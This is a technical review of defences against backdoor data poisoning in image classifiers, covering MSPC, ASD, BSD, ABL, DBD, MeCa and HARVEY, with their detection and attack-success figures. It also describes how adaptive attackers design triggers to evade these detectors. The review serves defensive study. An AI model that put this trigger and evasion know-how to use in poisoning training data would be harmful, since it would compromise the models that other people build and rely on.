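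On CIFAR-10 the false positive rate is between 10% and 17% whether the attacker poisons 5,000 images or 150. The number of false alarms therefore hardly changes as the poison gets rarer, and precision falls sharply. Against the adaptive blend attack, MSPC flags 44 clean images for every poisoned one. Finding 90% of such rare poison without clean data is still an achievement, but a defender who discarded every flagged image would lose an eighth of the dataset.

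The mask and the shift improve on plain SPC. At the equivalent threshold of 0.5, plain SPC found only 57% of the BadNets poison on CIFAR-10 and flagged 18.9% of the clean images. On the ImageNet subset, plain SPC already found 99% of the BadNets poison, but the mask and the shift cut false alarms from 15.7% of the clean images to 0.6%.

At a 5% poisoning rate, MSPC's average TPR on CIFAR-10 fell to 83% for Blend and 86% for TUAP, and varied widely between runs. It stayed at 99.9% or higher for BadNets and Trojan, and rose from 87.9% to 99.9% for WaNet.

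### Retraining without the flagged images

Pal and colleagues also trained new networks on the images that MSPC had not flagged, which shows how useful the split is. They do not recommend this as a defence, since a user might prefer to make an existing model unlearn the flagged images.

| Test | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 88.36% | 81.35% | 100% | 0.52% |
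| CIFAR-10, Blend | 88.29% | 79.28% | 100% | 3.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' attack | 89.36% | 83.08% | 99.31% | 2.59% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 88.62% | 79.58% | 100% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 88.20% | 79.40% | 98.53% | 32.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 53.04% | 54.09% | 99.24% | 0.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 53.16% | 53.55% | 99.84% | 32.41% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 62.43% | 62.39% | 99.99% | 0.08% |
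| ImageNet subset, Blend | 62.04% | 62.61% | 99.61% | 89.29% |

Clean accuracy fell by six to nine points on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on the other two datasets. Losing one whole class would cause a nine-point drop, but losing 10% of the clean images at random normally would not. A CIFAR-10 network that has never seen the target class gets every test image of that class wrong, so it should keep about nine-tenths of its accuracy. This gives an expected accuracy of 79.8% for Trojan, 79.5% for Blend and 79.4% for WaNet, all within 0.2 points of the measured values. In a dataset with 200 classes, losing one class lowers accuracy by less than half a point.

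The detection results fit the same explanation. Consider a crude rule that flags every image the network assigns to the target class. It catches all the poison in a label-changing attack, as long as the network has learned the poisoned labels, and it wrongly flags the clean images of one class. That is 10% or 11% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% in a dataset with 200 classes. MSPC's FPRs are 10% to 17% and 0.3% to 0.6%. For a rule that only answers yes or no,

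$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2},$$

so the crude rule has an AUROC of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.997 or 0.998 with 200 classes. MSPC's AUROC was 0.951 for BadNets, 0.953 for Blend and 0.955 for Trojan on CIFAR-10, and 0.998 for BadNets on both larger datasets.

This may happen because the network classifies most masked clean images as the target class, as it did with the masked cat, so clean images that belong to that class keep their predictions. It may do this because the attacker's additions gave the target class far more training images than any other class.

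The match is not proof, because Pal and colleagues do not report which classes the false alarms came from. On the ImageNet subset with Blend, the FPR of 0.3% is too low for the false alarms to include the whole target class. The clean-label attacks are also hard to interpret. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the dataset, so if the stated 10% poisoning rate is a share of the whole dataset, those attacks left no clean images in the target class.

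If the explanation is right, MSPC finds the target class without any information about the attack but does little to separate poisoned images from clean ones within it. The near-zero ASRs on CIFAR-10 would then be weaker evidence than they seem, since a network trained without the target class would not learn to predict it, whether or not an image carries the trigger. The ASR of exactly 0.00% for Trojan in all three runs supports this explanation, because even a network without a backdoor usually misclassifies a few triggered images as the target class. The images that MSPC clears would also make poor reference data, because they would lack examples of the target class, where a defender needs clean images most.

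### How much missed poison is enough

The high ASRs in the table come instead from poisoned samples that MSPC missed. On the ImageNet subset with Blend, MSPC had an AUROC of 0.984, a TPR of 93.5% and an FPR of 0.3%, but the retrained networks still classified 89.29% of triggered images as the target class.

Out of every 100,000 images in that test, 10,000 are poisoned, and MSPC misses 650 of them. It keeps 89,730 of the 90,000 clean images, so poison makes up 650 of the remaining 90,380 images, or 0.7%. But all 650 carry the same label. With 200 equally large classes, each class has only 500 images per 100,000, so the missed poison still outnumbers the clean images in the target class.

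An attacker who poisons 10% of such a dataset adds about 20 times as many images as the target class originally had, so a detector that misses 5% of them leaves about as many poisoned images as the class had originally. On Tiny ImageNet, MSPC missed an average of 2.1% of the Blend poison, or 210 images, and the ASR after retraining averaged 32%, with large differences between runs. A TPR that would be excellent for a small attack can therefore be far too low for a large one, and the defender cannot tell from the TPR or the AUROC which case applies.

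The WaNet average on CIFAR-10 includes one run in which the defense failed completely. The three ASRs have a mean of 32.94% and a standard deviation of 46.59 points, which fits two runs at 0% and one at about 99%. The TPRs fit the same pattern, with two runs at 100% and one at about 64%, which would leave about 1,800 poisoned images in the data. A defender runs the method once and would not know whether that run had failed.

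### An attacker who knows the mask

Pal and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and has a copy of its fitted mask. The new trigger evaded detection on the network it was designed for. The average score of the poisoned images dropped from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the clean average of −0.68, and the backdoor kept an ASR of 100%. But a defender trains a new network on the data they receive. When Pal and colleagues trained a new network on data in which 10% of the samples carried the new trigger, MSPC had an AUROC of 0.9546. They suggest that the mask may differ between runs, or that the trigger evades detection only on the network it was made for.

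The paper gives the standard deviation of that AUROC over three runs as 0.3333, which is impossible. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so three values with a mean of 0.9546 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.08. The figure is probably a misprint, but without the correct one we don't know how much the result varied. Pal and colleagues also give no TPR or FPR at the zero threshold for this test, so the test is evidence only about the ranking.

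### Later tests by others

MSPC has had little independent testing. Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Yang and colleagues (2026) each compared their own detector with eight others, a partly different set in each study, but neither included MSPC. The exception is *RPP*, which proposes a rival detector and tests MSPC against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over the ten attacks for the ordinary, balanced dataset.

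| Detector | Average TPR | Lowest TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 9% | 11% |
| SCALE-UP | 79% | 45% | 21% |
| MSPC | 86% | 67% | 19% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% | 69% | 10% |
| RPP | 95% | 89% | 9% |

The last two detectors use clean samples. Among the four older methods that Pal and colleagues class as free of clean data, MSPC found the most poison and had the best worst-case result. It found 82% of the poison from Narcissus, while spectral signatures and activation clustering found about a tenth. It also found 90% of the poison from ISSBA, so the shared mask worked even though each image had its own trigger pattern. MSPC's advantage over SCALE-UP, which scales pixels without a mask, is much smaller than in Pal and colleagues' own tests. For Trojan, MSPC found 67% of the poison, compared with 100% in 2024.

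MSPC's results got much worse when the classes differed in size. *RPP* keeps one class at full size, shrinks the other nine and has the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. With the small classes at half size, MSPC's average TPR was 77% and its FPR 28%. With them at a hundredth of the large class, the TPR was 31%, and at a two-hundredth it was 17%. In the last case, the large class, which is also the target, makes up about 96% of the clean data. MSPC's FPR there averaged 8%, so it was not flagging the whole target class.

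These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. The networks were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which Pal and colleagues avoid, though the ASR was above 90% in every test. The paper's appendix also describes MSPC as lowering the cross-entropy loss of clean samples while raising that of poisoned ones, which is what META-SIFT does, so its explanation of why MSPC fails on unequal classes is about a different method. The experiments may still have run the right code, since the paper states that it used official implementations where they existed.

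No published work appears to test MSPC on an unpoisoned dataset. The closest evidence is for a related detector that scales the network's parameters instead of the pixels. *IBD-PSC* reports that, on networks without a backdoor, this detector flagged 2% to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 6% to 7% of clean traffic-sign images and less than 0.4% of the images in a 200-class dataset. But it uses 100 clean samples to decide which layers to scale, so these rates may not carry over to MSPC.

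MSPC's formulas suggest that it could fail on unpoisoned data. If there is no trigger to find, the mask may shrink to nothing, as it can when the size penalty is too strong. MSPC would then flag every image in whichever class the network assigns to a black image. Refitting the mask to those images may not correct the mistake, because the empty mask already preserves their predictions and no mask is smaller. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, MSPC could therefore discard all 5,000 images of a class.

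## ASD and BSD: updating the split during training

A defender who only wants a safe model doesn't have to delete the suspected samples. Some defences sort the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool while the network is training, and train on the images in the polluted pool without their labels. They sort the data again after every epoch (one pass through the data).

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes ASD, a defence of this kind. ASD needs no estimate of the poison fraction, but it starts from ten trusted images per class. BSD, a defence from 2025, does not need these images.

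### Dropping the label and keeping the image

ASD trains on the two pools with semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. If $D_C$ is the clean pool and $D_P$ the polluted one, the network minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_C}\ell_s(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in D_P}\ell_u(\theta;x).$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled images. The second does not use the label $y$. MixMatch, ASD's default semi-supervised method, derives a label for each unlabelled image from the network's predictions on altered copies of it. It then sharpens this label, so that 70% "stop" and 30% "speed limit" becomes 84% and 16%, and trains the network to match it. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels.

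A stickered stop sign in the polluted pool therefore loses the attacker's label. If the network has no backdoor yet, it will probably predict "stop", and training on that prediction teaches it to ignore the sticker. But if the network has already learned the backdoor, it will predict "speed limit" and train on the attacker's label anyway, so the clean pool has to be nearly free of poison from the start. The polluted pool can contain thousands of clean images with little harm, since the network can usually predict their labels correctly.

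### Fixed splits: ABL, DBD and D-ST

Earlier defences also split the training data, but with fixed rules. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the network learning poisoned samples unusually fast. In the version that Gao and colleagues tested, ABL trains on all the data for 20 epochs and isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It trains for another 70 epochs without them, then makes the network unlearn them over five epochs.

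In CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is 500 images. If the attacker poisoned 2,500, at least 2,000 stay in the training data, and the final unlearning has to remove a backdoor that the network could learn from them. If the attacker poisoned 150, at least 350 of the isolated images are clean, and unlearning those lowers accuracy.

ABL also has a setting $\gamma$. When a sample's loss falls below $\gamma$, ABL pushes it back up, to keep the loss on clean samples from falling as low as the loss on poisoned ones. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the ASR to 1.1% with $\gamma=0$ but left it at 100% with each of the five other values tested. Against Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, only $\gamma=0.1$ worked. Gao and colleagues report the best result for each attack, but a defender could not choose $\gamma$ this way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

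Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), published by Huang and colleagues in 2022, treats samples with a low loss as clean. It first trains the network for 1,000 epochs without labels, so that similar-looking images get similar features. A stop sign with a sticker on it ends up near other stop signs. DBD then freezes these features and trains only the last layer on the given labels for ten epochs. If the stickered sign is labelled "speed limit", the label doesn't fit its features, so the sign's loss should be high. DBD keeps the labels on the half of the data with the lowest loss, removes them from the other half, and trains on both, updating the split as it goes.

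The loss here is symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a term proportional to $1-p(y\mid x)$ to the ordinary cross-entropy. Huang and colleagues chose it because it widens the gap between clean and poisoned samples.

ABL can treat a low loss as a sign of poison, and DBD can treat it as a sign of clean data, because they measure it on different networks. A network trained on all the labels learns the trigger early, so poisoned samples get a low loss. In a network that has not learned the trigger, they get a high loss because the attacker's labels don't match its predictions. Loss becomes a less reliable signal when the network is between these two states. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023) argues that the losses of poisoned and clean samples are often close and that the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate. It instead uses the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how uncertain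 they are, with a fixed threshold.

D-ST, another defence from 2022, splits the samples by how much the network's features change after a rotation or distortion, rather than by loss. Like SD-FCT, it assumes that poisoned samples change more. Samples that score below a lower threshold count as clean, those above an upper threshold count as poisoned, and the rest stay undecided. Leaving samples undecided reduces the damage from borderline cases but not from a score that ranks the samples wrongly. In Pal and colleagues' tests, SD-FCT ranked BadNets poison perfectly but did worse than chance on WaNet.

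### ASD: growing the clean pool

ASD begins with a clean pool of ten trusted images per class, called seeds, and a polluted pool containing the whole suspect dataset. On CIFAR-10, it trains for 120 epochs in three stages.

ASD grows the clean pool slowly during the first 60 epochs. Every five epochs, it raises the number of images it takes from each class by ten, choosing those with the lowest symmetric loss. By the end of this stage, the pool holds roughly 1,200 of the 50,000 images. Growing it faster raised accuracy sooner but let in many poisoned images, especially with WaNet and the clean-label attack. Choosing the lowest-loss images from the whole dataset instead of from each class made accuracy collapse, because some classes were barely represented.

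From epoch 60 to 90, ASD stops selecting class by class and takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest losses, which protects the target class. If an attacker poisons 20% of CIFAR-10 by relabelling 10,000 images from other classes, the target label covers 15,000 images, only 5,000 of them clean. Selecting half of each label as clean would therefore include at least 2,500 poisoned images. When Gao and colleagues kept the class-by-class selection in this stage, the defence failed against BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate.

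ASD rebuilds the pool from scratch after every epoch, so a poisoned image that enters the pool in one epoch can be removed in the next. This is impossible in ABL because it isolates its samples only once.

### The meta-split

After 90 epochs, the network classifies most clean images correctly and gives most poisoned ones a label other than the attacker's. But some clean images are hard, and their loss is as high as that of the poisoned ones, so selecting by loss leaves both unlabelled. In a test without the third stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

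The third stage separates the two groups by how quickly they can be learned. ASD makes a copy of the network, which Gao and colleagues call the virtual model, and trains it on the entire suspect dataset with the given labels. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\theta'$ for those of the trained copy, each sample gets the score

$$\Delta_i=\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)-\ell(\theta';x_i,y_i),$$

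which is the amount by which its loss fell. ASD puts the half of the dataset with the smallest $\Delta_i$ into the clean pool and throws the copy away.

Two invented photographs illustrate the effect. One is a stop sign half covered in snow, correctly labelled "stop". The other is a stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". For simplicity, the table uses ordinary cross-entropy.

| Photograph | Probability of its label before | Loss before | Probability of its label after | Loss after | Fall in loss |
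|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, covered in snow | 5% | 3.00 | 8% | 2.53 | 0.47 |
| Poisoned, with sticker | 4% | 3.22 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.17 |

The two losses before the trial are so close that a small change in either could reverse their order. After the trial, the poisoned image's loss has fallen almost seven times as much as the snowy sign's. Every other poisoned image has the same sticker and label, so they all push the copy towards the same simple rule. Few other photographs show a sign under snow, and the copy learns little about it in such a short time. Easy clean images also stay in the pool, because a loss of 0.02 can't fall by more than 0.02.

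The trial must be long enough for the copy to learn the trigger but too short for it to learn the hard images. Gao and colleagues write the trial as a single gradient step but list a full epoch in their settings. With several epochs, the copy also learned the hard images, so their loss fell sharply and ASD no longer selected them. When the learning rate was too low, the copy didn't learn the easy images either, and these filled the pool instead of the hard ones. When all the copy's layers could change and only 1% of the data was poisoned, the gap between poisoned and clean images narrowed and poisoned images entered the pool.

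The number of layers therefore matters, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In the main text, the copy updates its last three layers with the Adam optimiser, while in the appendix it updates half the feature layers and the final layer with plain stochastic gradient descent. Gao and colleagues also changed the learning rate from 0.015 to 0.02 for a face dataset and to 0.01 for one type of network. A defender who has no samples known to be poisoned would have trouble making such adjustments.

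The meta-split could also miss poisoned images that have no trigger. A randomly mislabelled image shares no pattern with other poisoned images, so the copy would learn it as slowly as a hard clean image, such as a sign under snow, and ASD would mistake it for one. Gao and colleagues did not test any attack that changes only labels.

### The fractions the user sets

ASD replaces the detection threshold with shares and schedules that the user chooses in advance.

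| Setting | Value on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Trusted seeds | 10 per class |
| Growth of the clean pool in stage 1 | 10 per class every 5 epochs |
| Share of the data kept as clean in stage 2 | 50% |
| Share of the data kept as clean in stage 3 | 50% |
| Last epoch of each stage | 60, 90 and 120 |

The two 50% shares are not estimates of how much of the data is clean. If 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a perfect ranking puts all 2,500 poisoned images in the polluted pool with 22,500 clean ones. ASD would then have an FPR of 47% and a precision of 10% as a detector, but training loses little because the network still learns from the 22,500 clean images. The share only has to be small enough to keep poisoned images out of the clean pool and large enough for the network to learn every class. Gao and colleagues varied the share and found clean accuracy above 90% and an ASR below 5% at every value they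 tested.

The clean pool also doesn't have to be pure. Gao and colleagues report that, against an input-aware trigger, the highest "split rate" of poisoned samples in ASD's clean pool was 1.1%. That is about 27 poisoned images if the rate is a share of the poison, or about 275 if it is a share of a pool of 25,000. Even so, the final ASR was 1.3%.

### Accuracy, attack success and cost

The main comparison used a 5% poisoning rate, except for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which poisoned 25% of the target class. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both as percentages on CIFAR-10.

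| Attack | ASD | DBD | ABL, best setting | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.4 / 1.2 | 92.3 / 0.8 | 93.8 / 1.1 | 94.9 / 100 |
| Blend | 93.7 / 1.6 | 91.7 / 0.7 | 91.9 / 1.6 | 94.1 / 98.3 |
| WaNet, simplified | 93.1 / 1.7 | 91.4 / 0 | 84.1 / 2.2 | 93.6 / 99.9 |
| Input-aware trigger | 93.2 / 1.3 | 91.6 / 100 | 93.4 / 5.1 | 94.2 / 100 |
| Refool | 93.5 / 0 | 91.5 / 0.5 | 82.7 / 1.3 | 93.8 / 98.2 |
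| Clean-label | 93.1 / 0.9 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 1.3 | 94.4 / 99.9 |

ASD has the most consistent results, though not always the lowest ASR. DBD had a lower ASR than ASD on four of the six attacks but failed completely against the input-aware trigger. Across CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and a 30-class part of ImageNet, DBD's ASR was about 100% in four of 18 tests. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the ten epochs in which DBD trains its last layer on all the labels, including the attacker's. ABL had low ASRs against WaNet and Refool, but it isolated clean images along with the poisoned ones and unlearned both. On a dataset of faces, ABL's average ASR was 50.3% even with the best setting for each attack, compared with 0.5% for ASD.

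ASD also kept the ASR at or below 3.9% when BadNets, Blend and WaNet poisoned between 1% and 20% of CIFAR-10. The ASR for Blend and WaNet was highest at 1%, which fits the idea that a rarer trigger is harder for the virtual model to learn. At 0.6%, the lowest level tested, the clean-label attack had an ASR of 3.1%. Some attacks in other studies work with half as much poison, and the gap in $\Delta_i$ could be even smaller for them.

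The 20% result is perhaps more impressive, because up to two-thirds of the images with the target label were then poisoned, and META-SIFT fails when half of them are. ASD uses its trusted seeds to identify which side is clean. It also doesn't require the attack to have a single target class. In an attack that shifted every class's label by one, ASD cut the ASR from 89.6% to 3.6%, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

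On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASD reached a clean accuracy of 93.8%. A defender who runs it as a precaution therefore loses little.

Gao and colleagues also tested ASD against attackers who know the defence. These attackers designed a trigger to make the loss fall similarly for poisoned and clean samples. Its ASR was 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. The attackers had to design the trigger on their own network, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it didn't transfer to the network ASD was training, which changed constantly.

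ASD took 2.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 53 minutes for ABL and 12.7 hours for DBD. Trying all six values of $\gamma$ would take ABL more than five hours. DBD spent about two-thirds of its time learning features without labels. On the ImageNet subset, DBD took 62 hours and ASD took 7.5. With the meta-split, ASD's third stage took only 30 seconds longer than its second, which had the same number of epochs. Adding the meta-split to DBD shortened its last stage from 190 epochs to 25, with a clean accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 4%.

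*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) argues that ASD is less effective, despite its trusted images, because a split may be unreliable while the network is still changing. It proposes extracting a clean subset to train on instead.

### How much depends on the seeds

ASD depends on its 100 clean seed images, though they make up only 0.2% of CIFAR-10. With ten seeds, the attack success rate was 99.1% for Blend and 99.7% for WaNet. With 50, the rates were 10.4% and 6.2%. Starting from random pools instead of running the first stage completely disrupted the defence.

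The seeds must also be almost free of poison. Gao and colleagues replaced some of the 100 with poisoned images.

| Poisoned seeds | BadNets, ASR | Blend, ASR | WaNet, ASR | Clean-label, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

For two of the attacks, one more poisoned image made a nearly perfect defence fail completely. One would expect such a sudden change if the network learns the backdoor early and then predicts the attacker's label for the polluted pool, so that each round of training reinforces the error.

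Drawing the seeds at random from the suspect data would risk including poisoned images. If the attacker relabels 2,500 CIFAR-10 images as the target class, a third of the 7,500 images with that label are poisoned, and ten images drawn from them have a 44% chance of including at least four poisoned ones. If most of each class is clean, META-SIFT could supply the 100 seeds, because it can usually select far more images than that safely.

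Gao and colleagues also tried taking the trusted samples from another dataset. They trained a network on 100 clean ImageNet images together with the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, then fitted its last layer to the suspect labels for one epoch. The network was only about 52% accurate, but ASD could start from it and reach a clean accuracy of at least 92.1% with an ASR of at most 3.5%. This removes the need for trusted samples from the suspect dataset itself, but still requires trusted images from another source, and ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 much more than it resembles home videos of children or chest X-rays.

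### BSD: two views and no seeds

*Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (BSD; Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) needs no clean seed images. It relies on the attacker's target label, which is easier to obtain than clean images, and on making good use of hard clean samples. BSD splits the data in two ways. Open set recognition-based splitting (OSS) uses the network's semantic representation of each image, while altruistic model-based data splitting (ALS) uses loss statistics, which reflect how hard each image is to learn.

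Open-set recognition detects inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. It could help separate clean samples from poisoned ones once the target label is known. In the stop-sign example, if a model is trained on every class except "speed limit", a real speed-limit sign should match none of its classes, while a stickered stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign. The images labelled "speed limit" that match none of the model's classes are therefore probably clean.

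The semantic test alone would miss a clean-label attack, because a patched bird labelled "bird" is as unfamiliar as any other bird to a model that never learned birds. A second test based on the loss could still catch the attack if the network learns the patch quickly. Knowing the target label also doesn't help against an attack that shifts every class, because there is no single target label. BSD replaces ASD's trusted images with an estimate of the attacker's target class, and a wrong estimate could lead it to apply the semantic test to the wrong images.

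Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats existing defences by over 20% in average Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). The usual definition of this measure is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+\max(0,\text{fall in ASR})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2}.$$

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that removes the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy scores close to 1. Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 averages give DERs of 0.99 for ASD, 0.96 for ABL and 0.90 for DBD. The maximum is 1, so no defence could beat any of these by 20%. For BSD to lead by that much, its rivals must have averaged at most about 0.83 in Shen and colleagues' tests, far below their 2023 results.

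Such a drop is plausible. ABL's 2023 figures depend on choosing $\gamma$ with knowledge of the ASR, and DBD's average already includes one complete failure. A DER of 0.8 can mean a defence removes three of five backdoors and leaves the other two intact. BSD's lead may therefore come mainly from avoiding complete failures, which matters more to a defender than lowering ASR by a fraction of a point.

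### MeCa and the trap class

In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) present MeCa, a defence that also needs neither trusted data nor the poison fraction. It starts from adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. The researchers found that poisoned images resist these changes better than clean ones, presumably because the trigger still pushes the prediction towards the target class.

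D-ST assumes nearly the reverse, that poisoned samples are more sensitive to change than clean ones. Both assumptions can hold because they involve different kinds of change. Rotating an image can move or distort its trigger, whereas a slight perturbation may leave the trigger working. A defence that tests for sensitivity therefore has to choose a suitable kind of change without having seen the trigger.

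MeCa works in three phases:

1. It uses the perturbations to pick a small number of clean samples, makes the network unlearn them and retrains it on the remaining data. This weakens what the network knows about clean images and strengthens the backdoor.
2. It runs the strengthened network on the whole dataset. Samples whose given label the network gets wrong count as clean, and the others as poisoned.
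3. It trains a new network on the clean samples, gives the poisoned ones new labels and uses both for fine-tuning.

The second phase has a built-in threshold, since it sorts samples by whether the network's prediction matches the label. It also reverses ASD's approach, because the network that sorts the data is meant to have learned the backdoor and little else, as in HARVEY, the defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026). The accuracy of the split then depends on how far the network has lost its ability to classify clean images, because any clean image it still classifies correctly counts as poisoned.

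Pu and colleagues tested MeCa on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, against eight attacks, three of them designed to evade defences. The researchers report an average attack success rate of almost 0.00% and a negligible loss of accuracy. Relabelling images in the third phase is a reasonable way to recover those that the second phase wrongly rejected, though a wrong label could put an error back into the training data.

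*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) assigns the suspected poisoned images to an extra "trap" class and trains the network with that class included. The network may still learn the trigger, but it then classifies a stop sign with a sticker as the trap class instead of as a speed limit.

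## HARVEY: training a deliberately backdoored model to find the poison

HARVEY finds poisoned samples by training a network that learns the backdoor well and little else. Such a network should confidently assign a stickered stop sign to the attacker's label, "speed limit", but have low confidence in its prediction for an ordinary stop sign. HARVEY therefore treats the samples whose labels the network predicts with confidence as suspect. Zhao and Wressnegger published the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* in 2025 and posted a version with appendices in 2026. HARVEY needs no trusted samples and no estimate of the poison fraction, but it assumes that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones.

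DBD and ASD sort the data with a network that has learned the clean images but not the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that learning the clean images is harder than learning the backdoor. A network needs a long time to learn ten kinds of object, and some clean images still have a high loss at the end of training. It can learn a trigger in a few epochs because a trigger is one simple pattern.

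### CBD, the forerunner

CBD, an earlier defence introduced in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also trains a backdoored network on purpose. It trains this network on the whole suspect dataset for only about five epochs. By then the network's loss on the poisoned samples is close to zero, but it is still learning the clean ones. CBD then freezes this network and trains a second one to differ from it.

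The second network gives each sample a weight that depends on both networks' losses:

$$w_i=\frac{\ell_i^{\text{first}}}{\ell_i^{\text{first}}+\ell_i^{\text{second}}}.$$

A poisoned sample with a loss of 0.01 on the first network and 2 on the second gets a weight of 0.005, so the second network hardly learns from it. A clean sample with losses of 1.5 and 0.5 gets 0.75. CBD also penalises the second network if its features depend on those of the first. To measure this dependence, CBD trains a third network to classify pairs of features as real (both from the same image) or shuffled.

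CBD needs no threshold because it never splits the data, but someone has to decide when to stop training the first network. If training runs too long, the first network also learns about clean images, and the second network then avoids features it needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues concede that knowledge of the backdoor is hard to separate completely from knowledge of clean images. They report an average ASR of around 1% over six attacks.

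### A loss with a built-in midpoint

HARVEY scores samples by reverse cross-entropy (RCE), one of the two terms in the symmetric loss that DBD and ASD use. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and let $q_k$ be 1 for the sample's given label $y$ and 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, which reduces to $-\log p_y$. RCE swaps the two distributions:

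$$\ell_{\text{RCE}}=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k.$$

Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, Zhao and Wressnegger replace each zero with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ and write $C=-\log\epsilon$. The term for the given label disappears because $\log 1=0$, and every other term has the same factor $C$:

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}}=C\sum_{k\neq y}p_k=C(1-p_y).$$

This loss ranges from 0 to $C$, and HARVEY sets its threshold at $C/2$. Solving $C(1-p_y)=C/2$ gives $p_y=1/2$, whatever the value of $C$. HARVEY therefore flags a sample as suspicious if the network gives its label a probability above 50%. MeCa's rule is almost the same, flagging every sample whose label matches the prediction.

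The paper's values for $\epsilon$ and the threshold do not match. The stated $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ gives a threshold of 5.76, but the printed threshold is 4.6052, which corresponds to $10^{-4}$. The experiments probably used $10^{-4}$, because the axes of the loss histograms end at 10 and $10^{-5}$ would allow losses up to 11.5. With either value, the midpoint corresponds to a probability of one half.

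RCE and cross-entropy rank samples identically, because both fall as $p_y$ rises. They differ only in the spacing between scores, as the table shows for $\epsilon=10^{-4}$.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 8.29 |
| 0.7% | 4.96 | 9.15 |

Zhao and Wressnegger's evidence that RCE accounts for much of HARVEY's accuracy is weaker than it looks, because their test mainly compares thresholds. When they replaced RCE with cross-entropy and a threshold of 5.0, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.1–93.6% to 84–90%. A cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, so that version flagged as suspect every clean image whose label the model gave a probability above 0.7%. With the symmetric loss, a threshold of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of about 47%, close to HARVEY's own, and accuracy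 was 90–93%.

They also report that DBD isolated more poison with RCE than with the symmetric loss. DBD keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, and for a given network that half is the same under both losses. Unless they also changed DBD's selection rule, the gain must come from something other than the change of loss, such as variation between runs.

### The four stages

1. HARVEY trains a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, puts the half with the lowest loss in the suspected part, and discards the network.
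2. It starts a new network, the reference model, and trains it for 20 rounds to learn the suspected part and unlearn the rest. After each round it splits the whole dataset again.
3. It scores the remaining suspects with the reference model saved after the first round, and clears those with a high loss.
4. It trains the final network for 100 epochs on everything it has cleared.

Each round of the second stage begins with ten epochs on a set of suspects $S$, followed by one epoch on the cleared part. The two losses are

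$$\sum_{i\in S}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\lambda\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is ordinary cross-entropy and $B$ contains the cleared samples that the network currently classifies as labelled. The first loss comes from ABL. With $\gamma=0.01$, it keeps the probability of the label near 99% and discourages the network from overfitting the clean images among the suspects. The second loss has a minus sign, so lowering it makes the network worse on the cleared samples. The factor $\lambda=0.01$ keeps this from wrecking the network.

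HARVEY then scores all the data, flags every sample that scores above 50%, and trains the next round on the half of the flagged samples with the lowest loss. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned. If the first stage flags them all, they make up 20% of the 25,000 images it flags. If the reference model then flags 12,000 images, the next training set has 6,000, up to 83% of which could be poisoned. Training on a higher share of poisoned images strengthens the backdoor, which should make the next split purer. In a test with the Blend attack, the split settled after about ten rounds.

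Some classes might drop out of the training set altogether, so HARVEY tops up each class to at least 1% of its original size.

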